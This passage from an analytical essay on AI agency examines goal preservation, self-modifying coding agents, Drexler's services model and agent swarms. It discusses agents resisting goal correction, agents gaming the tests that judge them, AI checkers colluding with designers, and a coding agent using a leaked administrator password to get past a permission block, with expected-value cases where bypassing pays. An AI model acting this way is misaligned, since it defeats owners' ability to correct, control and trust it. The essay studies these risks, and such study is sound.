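Omohundro argued that a rational agent has reason to keep its present goals, because its future self is then more likely to achieve them. Suppose the coding agent maximises the probability of a working program at the end of its run. Halfway through, its owner decides that a short program matters more and wants to change the agent's goal. The agent estimates that it will deliver a working program with probability 0.9 if it keeps its goal and 0.2 if it switches. A short, broken program would satisfy the new goal, but the agent has to decide before the switch, when it still judges outcomes by its present goal, and switching would lower the probability of a working program by 0.7.

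The agent would take large risks to avoid that loss. If resisting has a probability *p* that the owner ends the run and the repair fails, the agent resists whenever 0.9 × (1 − *p*) is above 0.2, which is true for any *p* below about 0.78. The same agent would accept an upgrade that raised its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.95 and left its goal alone. This combination worries theorists because an agent that started with a slightly wrong goal would become more capable while the goal stayed wrong.

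A bounded goal limits the problem because, as with shutdown, the agent has no reason to object to a change made after it has delivered the program. The problem also disappears if the agent's goal was to deliver whatever its owner currently asks for, since a new request doesn't change that goal. It applies in full to agents with a fixed goal that extends past the time of the correction.

### Three ways to judge a rewrite

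Whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates its own future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. In the paper's example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command to make its utility function return 1 whatever happens on the board.

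Give the coding agent the same bug, and suppose that after using it the agent would repair the program with probability 0.2, because it would no longer care. The three kinds of agent in the model then reach different verdicts:

| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 0.9 | 1 |
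| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how the change would affect its actions | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. Afterwards it might act only to stay in operation and keep its perfect score, or it might be indifferent to shutdown. The ignorant agent rates using the bug and not using it equally, so it may break itself by accident. The realistic agent does not use the bug.

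Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent with an optimal starting policy will only adopt policies that do equally well by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar result by requiring a strict gain before the agent changes anything. The later proof drops that requirement, so it also covers agents that break ties at random.

So even a maximiser preserves its goals only if it can foresee what a rewrite will do and judges the result by its present goals. The theorem also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. The chess agent could leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program so that it reports a win. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix a mistake. If the designers meant the agent to learn their values gradually, it would prefer to switch the learning off.

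### How small errors can grow

These results assume a perfect maximiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to an agent that starts out only within some margin ε of the best achievable total. The agent can earn at most 1 unit of utility per step, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. After *t* steps in which it could modify itself, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as large as

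min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most that any agent can earn from a given point onwards is 10. The possible loss starts at 0.01, reaches about 1 at step 45 and reaches the full 10 by step 67. It grows because of discounting: a loss of 1 at step 45 counts for only about 0.01 when valued from the start. An agent that makes errors of 0.01 may therefore adopt a policy that will behave badly by step 45. This matters a great deal if the designers cared about all the steps and added discounting only to keep the computation manageable, but hardly at all to someone who really does care that much less about later steps.

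Mistaken knowledge does less damage than imperfect optimisation. If an agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or the wrong discount rate, the ability to modify itself does not increase its worst-case loss. For example, if its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step and its discount factor is 0.9, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it has been running.

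The theorem describes a worst case, in which the agent can make any change at any time and nobody corrects it. A single bounded task is much safer. If the coding agent gives nearly equal weight to all 1,000 steps of its run, with γ = 0.9999, the possible loss grows by only about 10 per cent over the run. A long series of versions, each writing the next with nobody checking, would be closer to the case that Tětek and colleagues warn about.

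### Satisficers that rewrite themselves

An agent that accepts any plan above a threshold looks safer than a maximiser, but Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that it has no reason to stay that way. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E(*U*, if some agent maximises *U*) ≥ E(*U*, if some agent satisfices *U*).

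A satisficer can therefore reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. This may be the easiest way if the task is complicated and rewriting itself is simple.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by modifying itself. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can accept 9 or turn them down and receive 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected winnings would be 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, raising her expected winnings to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

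Others pointed out that Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy in advance, including a plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong agreed, but said she would then already be acting like a maximiser. Another commenter wanted to put the threshold inside the utility function, so that 10 paperclips are worth no more than 9. Such an agent would have no reason to modify itself, but it would still be a maximiser, with a ceiling on its utility. A ceiling alone does little to stop an agent from seizing resources.

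The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, not that it will. A coding agent with a threshold of 0.9 and an ordinary plan worth 0.95 can meet its threshold without modifying itself. As with the seized computers, the danger is greatest when the ordinary plan falls below the threshold. The danger also depends on how easily the agent can make itself a maximiser. No simple command does this to a frozen language model, but the agent could write a separate program that searches for the highest-scoring plan, then carry out the plan it finds.

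### Drexler's case for setting the worry aside

Drexler argues that nobody needs to build self-modifying maximisers, because developers can update an AI system from outside, whereas an organism has to grow, heal and learn by changing itself. He doesn't dispute that such maximisers would be dangerous.

He also separates learning from performance. A trained agent doesn't need to learn from the work it does, since learning can be left to the system that trains the next version. Humans both learn and perform, which may be why people expect a very capable AI system to be constantly improving itself.

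The same separation applies to rapid progress in AI. Some systems can propose designs, others can build or test them, and the products can include better builders. Drexler thinks this could increase progress per hour of human effort with no obvious limit, although no system in the process improves itself. In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), he describes automated AI research as a development process with "no persistent self", in which models are tools that come and go.

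His argument about timing seems the strongest. In the usual takeover story, an AI system first becomes good at improving AI and only later acquires the broad abilities that make it dangerous. Developers could therefore automate AI improvement before they had a dangerous agent. They could use that automation to speed up ordinary research, where they can test components separately and have competing systems criticise each other's designs. They would gain little from putting the whole process inside one opaque agent.

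This is a good case that self-rewriting agents are unnecessary, but people may build them anyway. Drexler concedes that powerful development services would make such agents easier to build, that someone will probably build one unless others prevent it, and that no clear line separates the safe services from the unsafe agents. The distinction is especially hard to draw for coding agents, because a coding agent could repair its own software like any other program, whereas a translation system can't improve itself by translating.

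### Four routes past frozen weights

A system with fixed weights can still change how it or its successor behaves by altering its memory, its permissions, the code that runs it or the successor's training. These routes matter for the formal results too, because Tětek and colleagues count influencing an operator, exploiting bugs and steering the development of a future AI as indirect self-modification.

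Memory is the most ordinary way for such systems to change their own behaviour. If the coding agent writes "the login tests are unreliable, ignore them" in its notes, every later run that reads the file may ignore those tests, whether or not the advice was sound. The agents in the Hugging Face incident affected one another through message boards in much the same way. An owner can read and delete notes more easily than parameters, but this helps only if someone checks the notes.

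Permissions are different because they affect what the agent can do, not its aims. Suppose a settings file lists the commands that the agent may run without asking. While fixing an unrelated fault, the agent adds the command that rents servers, perhaps because the approval requests were slowing it down. The change remains after the owner resets the agent, so the next run can spend money without approval. This kind of self-modification is probably the easiest to prevent, since few repairs require an agent to edit its own permissions and the owner can keep the file where the agent can't write to it.

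It is harder to keep an agent from influencing the training of a successor, because influencing that training may be its job. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a system write reward functions, which a reinforcement learning algorithm then used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The system practised on rewards for walking forwards. In the final test it had to write a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible, and its rewards nearly always produced robots that jumped. Rewards from a comparison system, which people had adapted to the task by hand, often produced robots that stood tall instead. The language model that wrote the rewards had fixed weights, but it largely determined what the robot learned to do.

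### Agents that rewrite their own code

The code around a language model controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and how often it retries. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

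Their system began with one simple coding agent that had two tools and ran on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming problems and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Some versions lost that ability, the kind of accident that Everitt and colleagues expect from an ignorant agent.

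After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and having a model choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues moved the best SWE-bench agent onto a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent on the same model. This shows that much of the improvement was in the agent's code and remained when the weights changed.

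Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. An agent that accepted only changes it expected to be improvements might never have led to the best agent. The archive kept the two lower-scoring versions because the rule for choosing among versions was outside the agents, and no agent could change it.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem, so the change happens within the episode. The survey also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a version's whole line of descendants is. This search resembles the outer loops that rewarded learners for effects on later episodes, except that here the designers want those effects.

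*Hyperagents* also lets the system rewrite its procedure for making improvements. The system's changes included adding a persistent memory and performance tracking. Its score for predicting whether conferences would accept new research papers rose to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing AI reviewer. It started at 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. Improvement procedures it had developed on papers and robots also helped it build better graders of mathematics solutions, although it had never practised on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues caution that they used a frozen model and fixed sets of tasks, and that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

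### Who judges the next version

These experiments support Drexler on one important point. The agents modified themselves extensively without needing goals of their own, and none chose its successor by its own standards. An outside test determined which versions did well. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a realistic maximiser protects its goals because it judges its own rewrites, but a development process can assign that judgement to something outside the system.

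The result then depends on how good the outside test is. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in which the model made up results for tests it hadn't run. They scored each version on whether the fault had gone. One version scored highly without solving the problem, and such gaming was more common when the agents could see the code that checked them.

A test also doesn't protect qualities it doesn't measure. Suppose each new version has a 1 per cent chance of losing the habit of asking before it deletes files, and no task in the benchmark involves deleting files. The probability that the habit survives 50 generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. If a separate check catches nine out of ten of these losses, the probability rises to 95 per cent. Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about safety in general, and suggest giving such systems an unmodifiable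 part that can halt the rest.

People still supplied most of the judgement in these systems. They chose the tasks, wrote the tests, froze the model and, in the main experiments, fixed the rule for selecting parents. But people are contributing less to the improvement procedure itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine typically scored 0 on paper review until people adapted it by hand, which raised its score to 0.59. The hyperagents reached 0.71 without such help, although the difference between 0.59 and 0.71 was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues have also begun to let the system change how it selects parents.

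AI research as a whole seems further from being automated, because models did poorly in 2026 when METR had them design evaluations and Epoch AI tried them on its own work. Drexler expects people to move from technical work towards describing tasks and evaluating results. That division of labour could last for some time if models take longer to become good at evaluation than at coding. But a laboratory whose systems produce new versions faster than its staff can examine them will be tempted to automate the examination too.

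When improvement happens through a development process, no agent needs to rewrite itself, but the problem of goal preservation can recur in the agents that do the developing. Suppose a coding agent's job is to prepare training data for its successor. If its only goal is to complete that job, it has no reason to influence the successor's goals beyond what its instructions specify. But suppose it has a goal that extends past the episode, and expects that goal to succeed with probability 0.9 if the successor shares it and 0.2 otherwise. Then, even with frozen weights, it has the same reason to slant the data as a self-modifying agent has to protect its own goals. Having people or an unrelated system write the tests for the successor would help, if the agent preparing the data can't see the tests.

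## Whether a system of services acts as one agent

An unrelated system that writes the tests for a successor is a useful check only if it doesn't work towards the same goal as the agent it is checking. Drexler's proposals often depend on such checks, in which some services propose plans and others criticise them. But many people in AI safety have assumed that a collection of rational, utility-maximising systems amounts to one larger agent. If they are right, splitting work among bounded services achieves little, because the collection could pursue a broad goal that none of its members has.

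Drexler considers the case for this assumption extremely weak. He replies that there is no canonical way to add up the members' utilities, that interactions among rational agents can leave all of them worse off, and that a client can check one member's advice against another's.

### Votes and sums

Suppose three services advise the owner of a faulty payment program. The owner can patch it, buy a replacement or have it rewritten. One service cares about speed of delivery, another about reliability, and another about independence from outside suppliers. Their utilities are:

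| Service | Patch | Buy | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Independence | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the services vote on each pair of plans. Patching beats buying because the speed and independence services prefer it. Buying beats rewriting because the speed and reliability services prefer it, and rewriting beats patching because the reliability and independence services prefer it. Each service has consistent preferences, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function over the plans can represent them.

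The result then depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the order effectively chooses the plan. If the owner first puts patching against buying and then puts the winner against rewriting, the group chooses to rewrite. If the owner starts with buying against rewriting, the group chooses to patch.

Adding up the utilities avoids the circle. The totals are 1.5 for patching, 1.6 for buying and 1.8 for rewriting, so rewriting wins. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so doubling every number in the speed row leaves that service's preferences unchanged. The totals then become 2.5, 2.2 and 1.8, and patching wins. So the services' preferences alone don't determine what the group prefers.

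### Rational services with poor joint results

Drexler's point about rational agents harming one another comes from game theory. Suppose two services use the same computers, and each can take a modest or a large share of them. If both take a modest share, each finishes its job with probability 0.9. If both take a large share, the computers slow down and each finishes with probability 0.7. If only one takes a large share, it finishes with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.6.

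Each service is more likely to finish its job if it takes a heavy share, whatever the other does. Taking one raises its probability of finishing from 0.9 to 0.95 if the other does not take one, and from 0.6 to 0.7 if the other does. Both therefore take a heavy share and finish with probability 0.7, although each would have finished with probability 0.9 if neither had. A single agent that cared equally about both jobs would never choose this outcome.

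A commenter asked whether this still holds for agents with a better decision theory. If both services run the same model and know that they will reach the same decision, the only possible results are 0.9 each and 0.7 each, so both should take a modest share. Another commenter replied that even such agents might not cooperate, depending on what they believe about each other. The first commenter's objection seems fairly strong for today's services, many of which are copies of one model.

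Drexler thinks a lack of cooperation between services is useful to the client. One service can compete with another for a job or look for faults in the other's plan, and the client can consult either. He argues that modelling the group as a single agent leaves out the client's choice of which service to consult, so this model has a different structure from one of separate services.

This difference doesn't settle whether the group pursues a goal. A company, for example, may pursue profit quite consistently even though a customer can talk to either its sales staff or its engineers.

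In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report in light of large language models and kept the claim that nobody can model competing service providers as a unitary maximiser. But he found language models far from reassuring, because they can imitate many kinds of people and so could readily act out the worst kinds of agent, whether or not rationality requires it. He had also expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general model could provide many of them.

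One reader replied that Drexler had never shown that his services in particular differ from a utility maximiser. That criticism is fair. The group with the shared computers shows that some groups of agents differ from one, but it doesn't follow that every group does. Drexler's replies establish that a system of services need not act as one agent. Whether a particular system does depends on how its members reach decisions, how developers train them and who directs them.

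### Bargaining

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions if two conditions hold. The preferences of the group and of every member must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group must follow its members whenever they all agree, including when they are all indifferent.

Bargaining can also make a group act like a maximiser on a given decision. If the members agree about probabilities and can settle disputes by drawing lots, then any deal that no member could improve on without making another worse off maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. For the payment program, equal weights favour rewriting, doubling the weight on speed favours patching, and doubling the weights on both speed and reliability favours buying. So we can't predict which plan the group will choose without knowing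 the weights.

Services that bargain separately over each job may also use different weights each time. They would then waste money across jobs, as a coding agent does when its spending varies from run to run. To avoid this, the services would need an agreement that covers many jobs, which is hard for systems that developers reset after each job.

Nate Soares and John Wentworth disagreed about how often groups would reach such agreements. In Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Wentworth describes a market of two traders, where Alice cares more about peppers and Bob cares more about mushrooms. Someone offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Alice accepts if she owns nearly everything, and Bob refuses if he does, even though the market price is three peppers per mushroom in both cases. Whether the trade happens depends on who owns what, which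 an outsider can't tell from the price.

Soares answered that the market can still have preferences about who gets what, rather than about total quantities. A utility function can then describe the market, but only by distinguishing outcomes more finely, which makes it less informative, as in Shah's construction.

Wentworth then described two offers that the market would turn down because each would make one trader worse off. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Together, the offers would give Alice two more peppers and leave Bob with what he started with. Soares said that clever traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper. They would need some shared idea of fairness to divide the gain, because their utility functions don't determine how to divide it.

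They might not even need side payments. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the market is offered a deal that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or the same deal with the names reversed. If both promise beforehand to accept whichever deal is offered, each expects to gain 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1 = $499,999.50. In *Why Not Subagents?*, a committee uses similar contracts to complete its preferences.

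By the end, Soares agreed that many current systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. Wentworth still thought that this weaker kind of efficiency describes most real systems better than agency does. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about what much more capable systems would do.

Services also have to be able to make deals. Drexler points out that a fixed function such as the translator can't negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another agent's purpose. Coding agents that exchange messages can, and those in the Hugging Face incident organised themselves without anyone telling them to. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to make deals by reasoning about one another's code, even when people set them against each other. In his example, a designer AI that secretly wants staples could promise half the universe to a checker AI that secretly wants paperclips, if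 the checker approves its designs.

Drexler's defence is to use varied critics that compete to find faults and have no memory of earlier encounters. Variety matters even without collusion. Three critics that each miss a certain kind of fault 10 per cent of the time will all miss it in one case in a thousand if their errors are independent, but may all miss it in one case in ten if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot.

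### Training a network towards one score

Developers can also make services work as a unit by training them end to end, which means adjusting every part of the system using the errors in its final results. For example, a commenter on Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* imagined a language service that supplies a classifier, a spelling corrector and a translator. Each would send its errors back to the language service, which could use them to improve what it supplies.

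The commenter conjectured that a network of services is equivalent to some utility-maximising agent if we can describe it as one large computation, possibly with random steps, and developers train it end to end. Shah broadly agreed, and said he rarely meant to draw a strict line between the two kinds of system. He thought the main problem would be opacity, because the services would pass each other information in an increasingly specialised form that people would find harder to read.

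The conjecture is trivially true if it allows any utility function. If it means that the network would value its training score, the conjecture is as doubtful as the same claim about a single agent.

However, end-to-end training threatens the independence of critics. Suppose a writing service and a reviewing service share one score, set by the customer. Fixing a certain fault delays delivery, which lowers the score by 2 points. If they leave the fault in, the customer notices it 30 per cent of the time and deducts 5 points, for an average loss of 1.5. Training will then favour a reviewer that doesn't report the fault. If developers instead trained the reviewer separately and gave it a point for every real fault it found, it would report this one.

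### A planner that directs the rest

A group can also act as one agent because one member makes the plans. Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) presents this as part of a dilemma for Drexler. It is harder to ensure that more powerful services are safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services for understanding and for writing would share that impression. He also expects people to design worse divisions of labour than unconstrained training would find.

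Somebody or something must also combine the services for each new task. Ngo thinks an overseer service would need a broad understanding of the world, and perhaps very long episodes, to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. He also expects companies to remove people who slow things down, until an AI system runs the firm with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

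A defender of Drexler's model answered that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. People could then monitor which services it calls on and limit the information each receives. The defender also expected people to stay in charge of nearly all important decisions, with AI advisers doing most of the work. Ngo replied that such a person would be more like a board of directors than a chief executive, ready to stop the AI while it ran the company.

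The dilemma is a good reason to doubt that splitting up a task makes it safe, but it applies more strongly to some tasks than to others. A service that extracts figures from company reports can do this very well without being able to do much harm. Power and breadth are hardest to separate in the overseer.

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, defend a modern version of Drexler's approach and accept that a highly capable general coordinator with access to everything would reintroduce the single large agent at a higher level. They suggest giving coordinators narrow mandates, using several independent coordinators that check one another, and having people make the decisions that matter most for safety. They also advise against giving any one agent access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication at the same time.

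A system of services could also develop a collective goal without a coordinator. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) build on Drexler's model but treat it as a source of risk. They argue that limited agents could together reach general intelligence, possibly without anyone noticing at the time. This could happen through a group with its own aims, like a company, or through something like a market. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and watching for clusters of agents that keep working closely together.

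### Agent swarms in 2026

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the best-documented commercial system of this kind. The system looks more like a company than a market. According to Moonshot, K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents through as many as 1,500 coordinated steps, with no roles fixed in advance. Its successor, K2.6, raised these limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps.

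The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train one agent, the orchestrator, to divide up a task and create sub-agents. The sub-agents stay frozen, and the training objective excludes their actions. Moonshot chose this over training all the agents together because joint training is unstable and makes it hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a result.

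So K2.5 is close to Ngo's overseer. It isn't the end-to-end network in the commenter's conjecture, and its sub-agents don't bargain. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of such systems, defines an agent swarm as a system in which a single orchestrator plans, creates the sub-agents and combines their results. The orchestrator chooses each sub-agent's role, underlying model and tools, and what information it receives.

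It therefore seems reasonable to treat a swarm like this as a single agent for the length of one job. Drexler's replies are weak here because the orchestrator settles disagreements among the sub-agents, allocates their work and writes the answer the client receives. But if the job is to repair one program with a fixed budget, the swarm can still be a bounded service with the same incentives as a lone coding agent, rather than an open-ended maximiser.

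In his 2023 review, Drexler expected the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions and coordinate other models, and so do the work of a general agent. He thought their parts would still be easier to monitor and correct, and their scattered, limited goals would make failures milder. K2.5 fits the forecast about versatile services well. The forecast about easier oversight and milder failures depends on keeping some parts outside the orchestrator's control. An orchestrator rewarded for the final score has no incentive to create a critic whose objections would lower that score. An owner who wants a second opinion would therefore do better to get it from a separate system that the orchestrator neither creates nor briefs.

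## What other models of task systems explain and what they miss

A second opinion can help an owner judge an agent's plan, but the owner also needs some idea of what the agent will do when the plan goes wrong. Suppose the coding agent is halfway through its eight hours when it finds that a full repair requires changing the payment database. It tries, but the system blocks the change because the agent lacks permission. The agent could stop and report this, ask the owner for access, or deliver a workaround that leaves the database alone. It has also seen an administrator's password in an old log file and could use it to get in.

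Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, separates capability from authority. The password gives the coding agent the capability to change the database but not the authority to do so. Foster also asks whether something an agent observes may change its goal, or only its beliefs about how to reach the goal. An agent that treats the refusal as one more fact about the machine will look for another way in, as it would after a failed test, while one that treats it as an instruction will leave the database alone.

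On the utility model, the password case is much like that of the seized computers. As before, a full repair is worth 1, the workaround 0.75 and a broken program 0. If using the password leads to a full repair with probability 0.95 and otherwise to a broken program, a maximiser uses it when breaking the rule lowers its utility by less than 0.2. If breaking the rule does not itself lower its utility, a chance above about 0.21 of being caught and stopped with nothing delivered is enough to deter it.

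An owner who doesn't know how much weight the agent gives to breaking the rule can't predict its choice but can still test the model. The model predicts that as the chance of detection rises, the agent will at some point switch from the password to the workaround and not switch back. It also predicts that rewording the refusal will make no difference if the agent's beliefs about the odds and consequences stay the same.

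### Functions and specifications

The simplest alternative to the utility-maximiser model treats a system as a function that either meets its specification or doesn't. Drexler treats the translator this way, and we can check its output without attributing goals to it. In the refusal case, this model predicts that the coding agent will do whatever its specification requires, such as returning an error message. If the specification doesn't cover refusals, the model predicts nothing.

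Specifications leave much of a coding agent's behaviour uncovered. Foster compares coding agents with the software that keeps a cluster of servers in a chosen state. That software acts on its own, but its developers fix its response to each kind of fault in advance and can inspect those rules before using it. A coding agent works out its course of action during the run. Its developers can test the system that generates the plans beforehand, but they can't inspect the plans because those don't exist yet. Foster describes a scale from fixed procedures to agents that have to discover what their own tools do. For systems closer to the second kind, a specification can still limit money, files and time, but it can't describe most of the behaviour within those limits.

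If the agent uses the password against a clear instruction, its developers will probably call this a bug and leave the specification unchanged. That makes the specification a good standard for judging the product but a poor predictor of what it will do.

### Learned patterns

Another model treats the agent as a bundle of patterns picked up in training, many of them from people. Language models learn to continue text written by humans, who have goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that a model may infer from its context what kind of person would be writing and produce words that serve that person's goals, even if the prompt never mentioned those goals. *The Resource Frame* calls this the mimicry channel. Drexler accepts that models learn patterns of self-preservation and power-seeking this way, but he thinks these patterns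 depend on context and are easier to change than an animal's drives, which organise everything about the animal.

What the coding agent does would then depend on what the refusal resembles. Programmers meet terse "permission denied" errors all the time and usually try to get round them. They are more likely to respect a note from a colleague. Suppose the owner writes two messages that give the same rule, the same reason and the same risk of detection, one in the style of an error log and the other in the style of a colleague's note. If the agent uses the password in 40 of 200 runs after the first and in 4 of 200 after the second, that is good evidence for learned patterns and against the utility model. (A defender could count each style of message as a different outcome, but then some utility function would fit any result at all.)

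If the agent behaved the same under both messages but responded smoothly to changes in the odds, that would count against the pattern model, especially in unfamiliar surroundings. Levine describes a test of this kind for a thermostat, which controls the temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. If we connect it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will chill a cold room further, and trigger more cooling as the room gets colder.

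An owner could similarly rewire the agent's machine so that familiar commands have new effects, and tell the agent about the change. An agent that relies only on habit would probably often make mistakes. Levine presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that handle such changes well. If an agent does almost as well as possible under every change in a large enough family, and we know its utility function, we can recover an approximately correct model of cause and effect from its choices. The theorem covers only simple decisions, and it doesn't show that the agent stores such a model anywhere.

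### Responsive agency

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler contrasts two ways of thinking about AI. In the "creature frame", people expect an intelligent system to have its own goals, preserve itself and resist its limits. In the "resource frame", they see AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape and direct. Drexler argues for the second frame by comparing how evolution and training select. Evolution keeps or discards whole organisms according to whether they survive and reproduce, whereas training adjusts a system's parameters according to how well it does its tasks, without scoring the system's own survival. He compares this with the breeding of dogs and cattle, which made them useful and pleasing to people and less able to live in the wild.

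He calls the result "responsive agency". A system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a prompt or a role, and has no goals of its own to pursue in between. Many copies of a system can still pool what they learn through shared updates, so knowledge persists even though no individual copy has any drive to persist.

After the refusal, a responsive agent might well look for a way into the database, since that could be part of the job as it understands it. But under Drexler's account, it shouldn't save the password for later jobs or keep trying after the owner cancels the repair. Doing either would be strong evidence against the account. The account is much less useful for predicting whether the agent will use the password tonight, which is what the owner most wants to know.

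It also leaves open whose prompts the agent responds to. Levine notes that in the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents took up a goal from another AI agent and not from any human. Foster traces this kind of problem to agents interpreting web pages and emails with the same machinery as their owner's instructions, so nothing in their structure separates an observation from a command. If the refusal message happened to include the words "log in as administrator to continue", a very responsive agent might do so.

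### The best program for the machine

Bounded optimality still uses a utility function, but the function is not part of the agent. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian start from the problem that any real machine needs time to work out which action has the highest expected utility. They also reject two weaker standards. The first requires only that an agent eventually find the right action, but such an agent may be useless, like a chess program that takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. The second requires an agent to first work out the best way to think about each decision, which may be harder than making the decision itself.

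So they look for the best program instead of the best action. If V is the average utility of the results over a set of environments **E**, then

perfect rationality: *f*\* = argmax V(*f*, **E**), over all functions *f* from observations to actions;

bounded optimality: *l*\* = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* that the machine *M* can run.

The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain it. A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must have the best average tournament result, counting losses on time.

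Their worked example is a mail sorter, which treats each letter as a separate episode and jams if it hasn't dealt with one letter before the next arrives. If it knows how long it has, it should run the single most accurate procedure that will finish in time. If the next letter could come at any moment, it may do better to get a quick answer first and then try to improve it.

The same reasoning applies to the coding agent. Suppose the full repair takes seven hours and the workaround takes two. If the agent is guaranteed eight hours, the best program starts with the repair. If the owner is equally likely to end the run at any moment in those eight hours, starting with the repair has an expected utility of 1/8 × 1 = 0.125, while starting with the workaround has an expected utility of 6/8 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

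Which program handles refusals best depends on what usually causes them. Suppose 95 in 100 refusals come from faults, such as a wrong setting, and the other five come from real prohibitions. The designer values getting round a fault at 1, getting round a prohibition at −5, and stopping to report at 0.6 in either case.

| Program | Average value to the designer |
|---|---|
| Report every refusal | 0.6 |
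| Go round every refusal | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70 |
| Check the owner's policy, then go round faults and report prohibitions | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98, less the cost of checking |

If checking lowers the score by 0.1, the best program checks. On a slower machine, where checking lowers the score by 0.4, the program that checks scores only 0.58, and the best program bypasses every refusal, including the real ones. A bounded-optimal agent can therefore do something in some cases that its designer would hate. We should expect such agents to have quick habits that suit the usual case, and we should expect those habits to change when developers optimise the program for a faster machine or a different mix of refusals.

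This model is hard to disprove. The best evidence would be a heavily optimised agent that kept a bad habit even though another program that needed no more computation would clearly do better. But nobody can search through all the programs, and training may have missed the better one. Russell and Subramanian prove their results for very simple agents, and they think strict bounded optimality is likely to be hard to achieve in anything much larger.

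### Goals as predictions

The last rival comes from neuroscience. Levine sets it out beside the utility model and shows how to translate most of one into the other. The agent has a goal distribution *g*, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. It then looks for a policy π with a low value of

F(π) = Σ E[−log *g*(*x*)] − Σ I(*z*; *x*),

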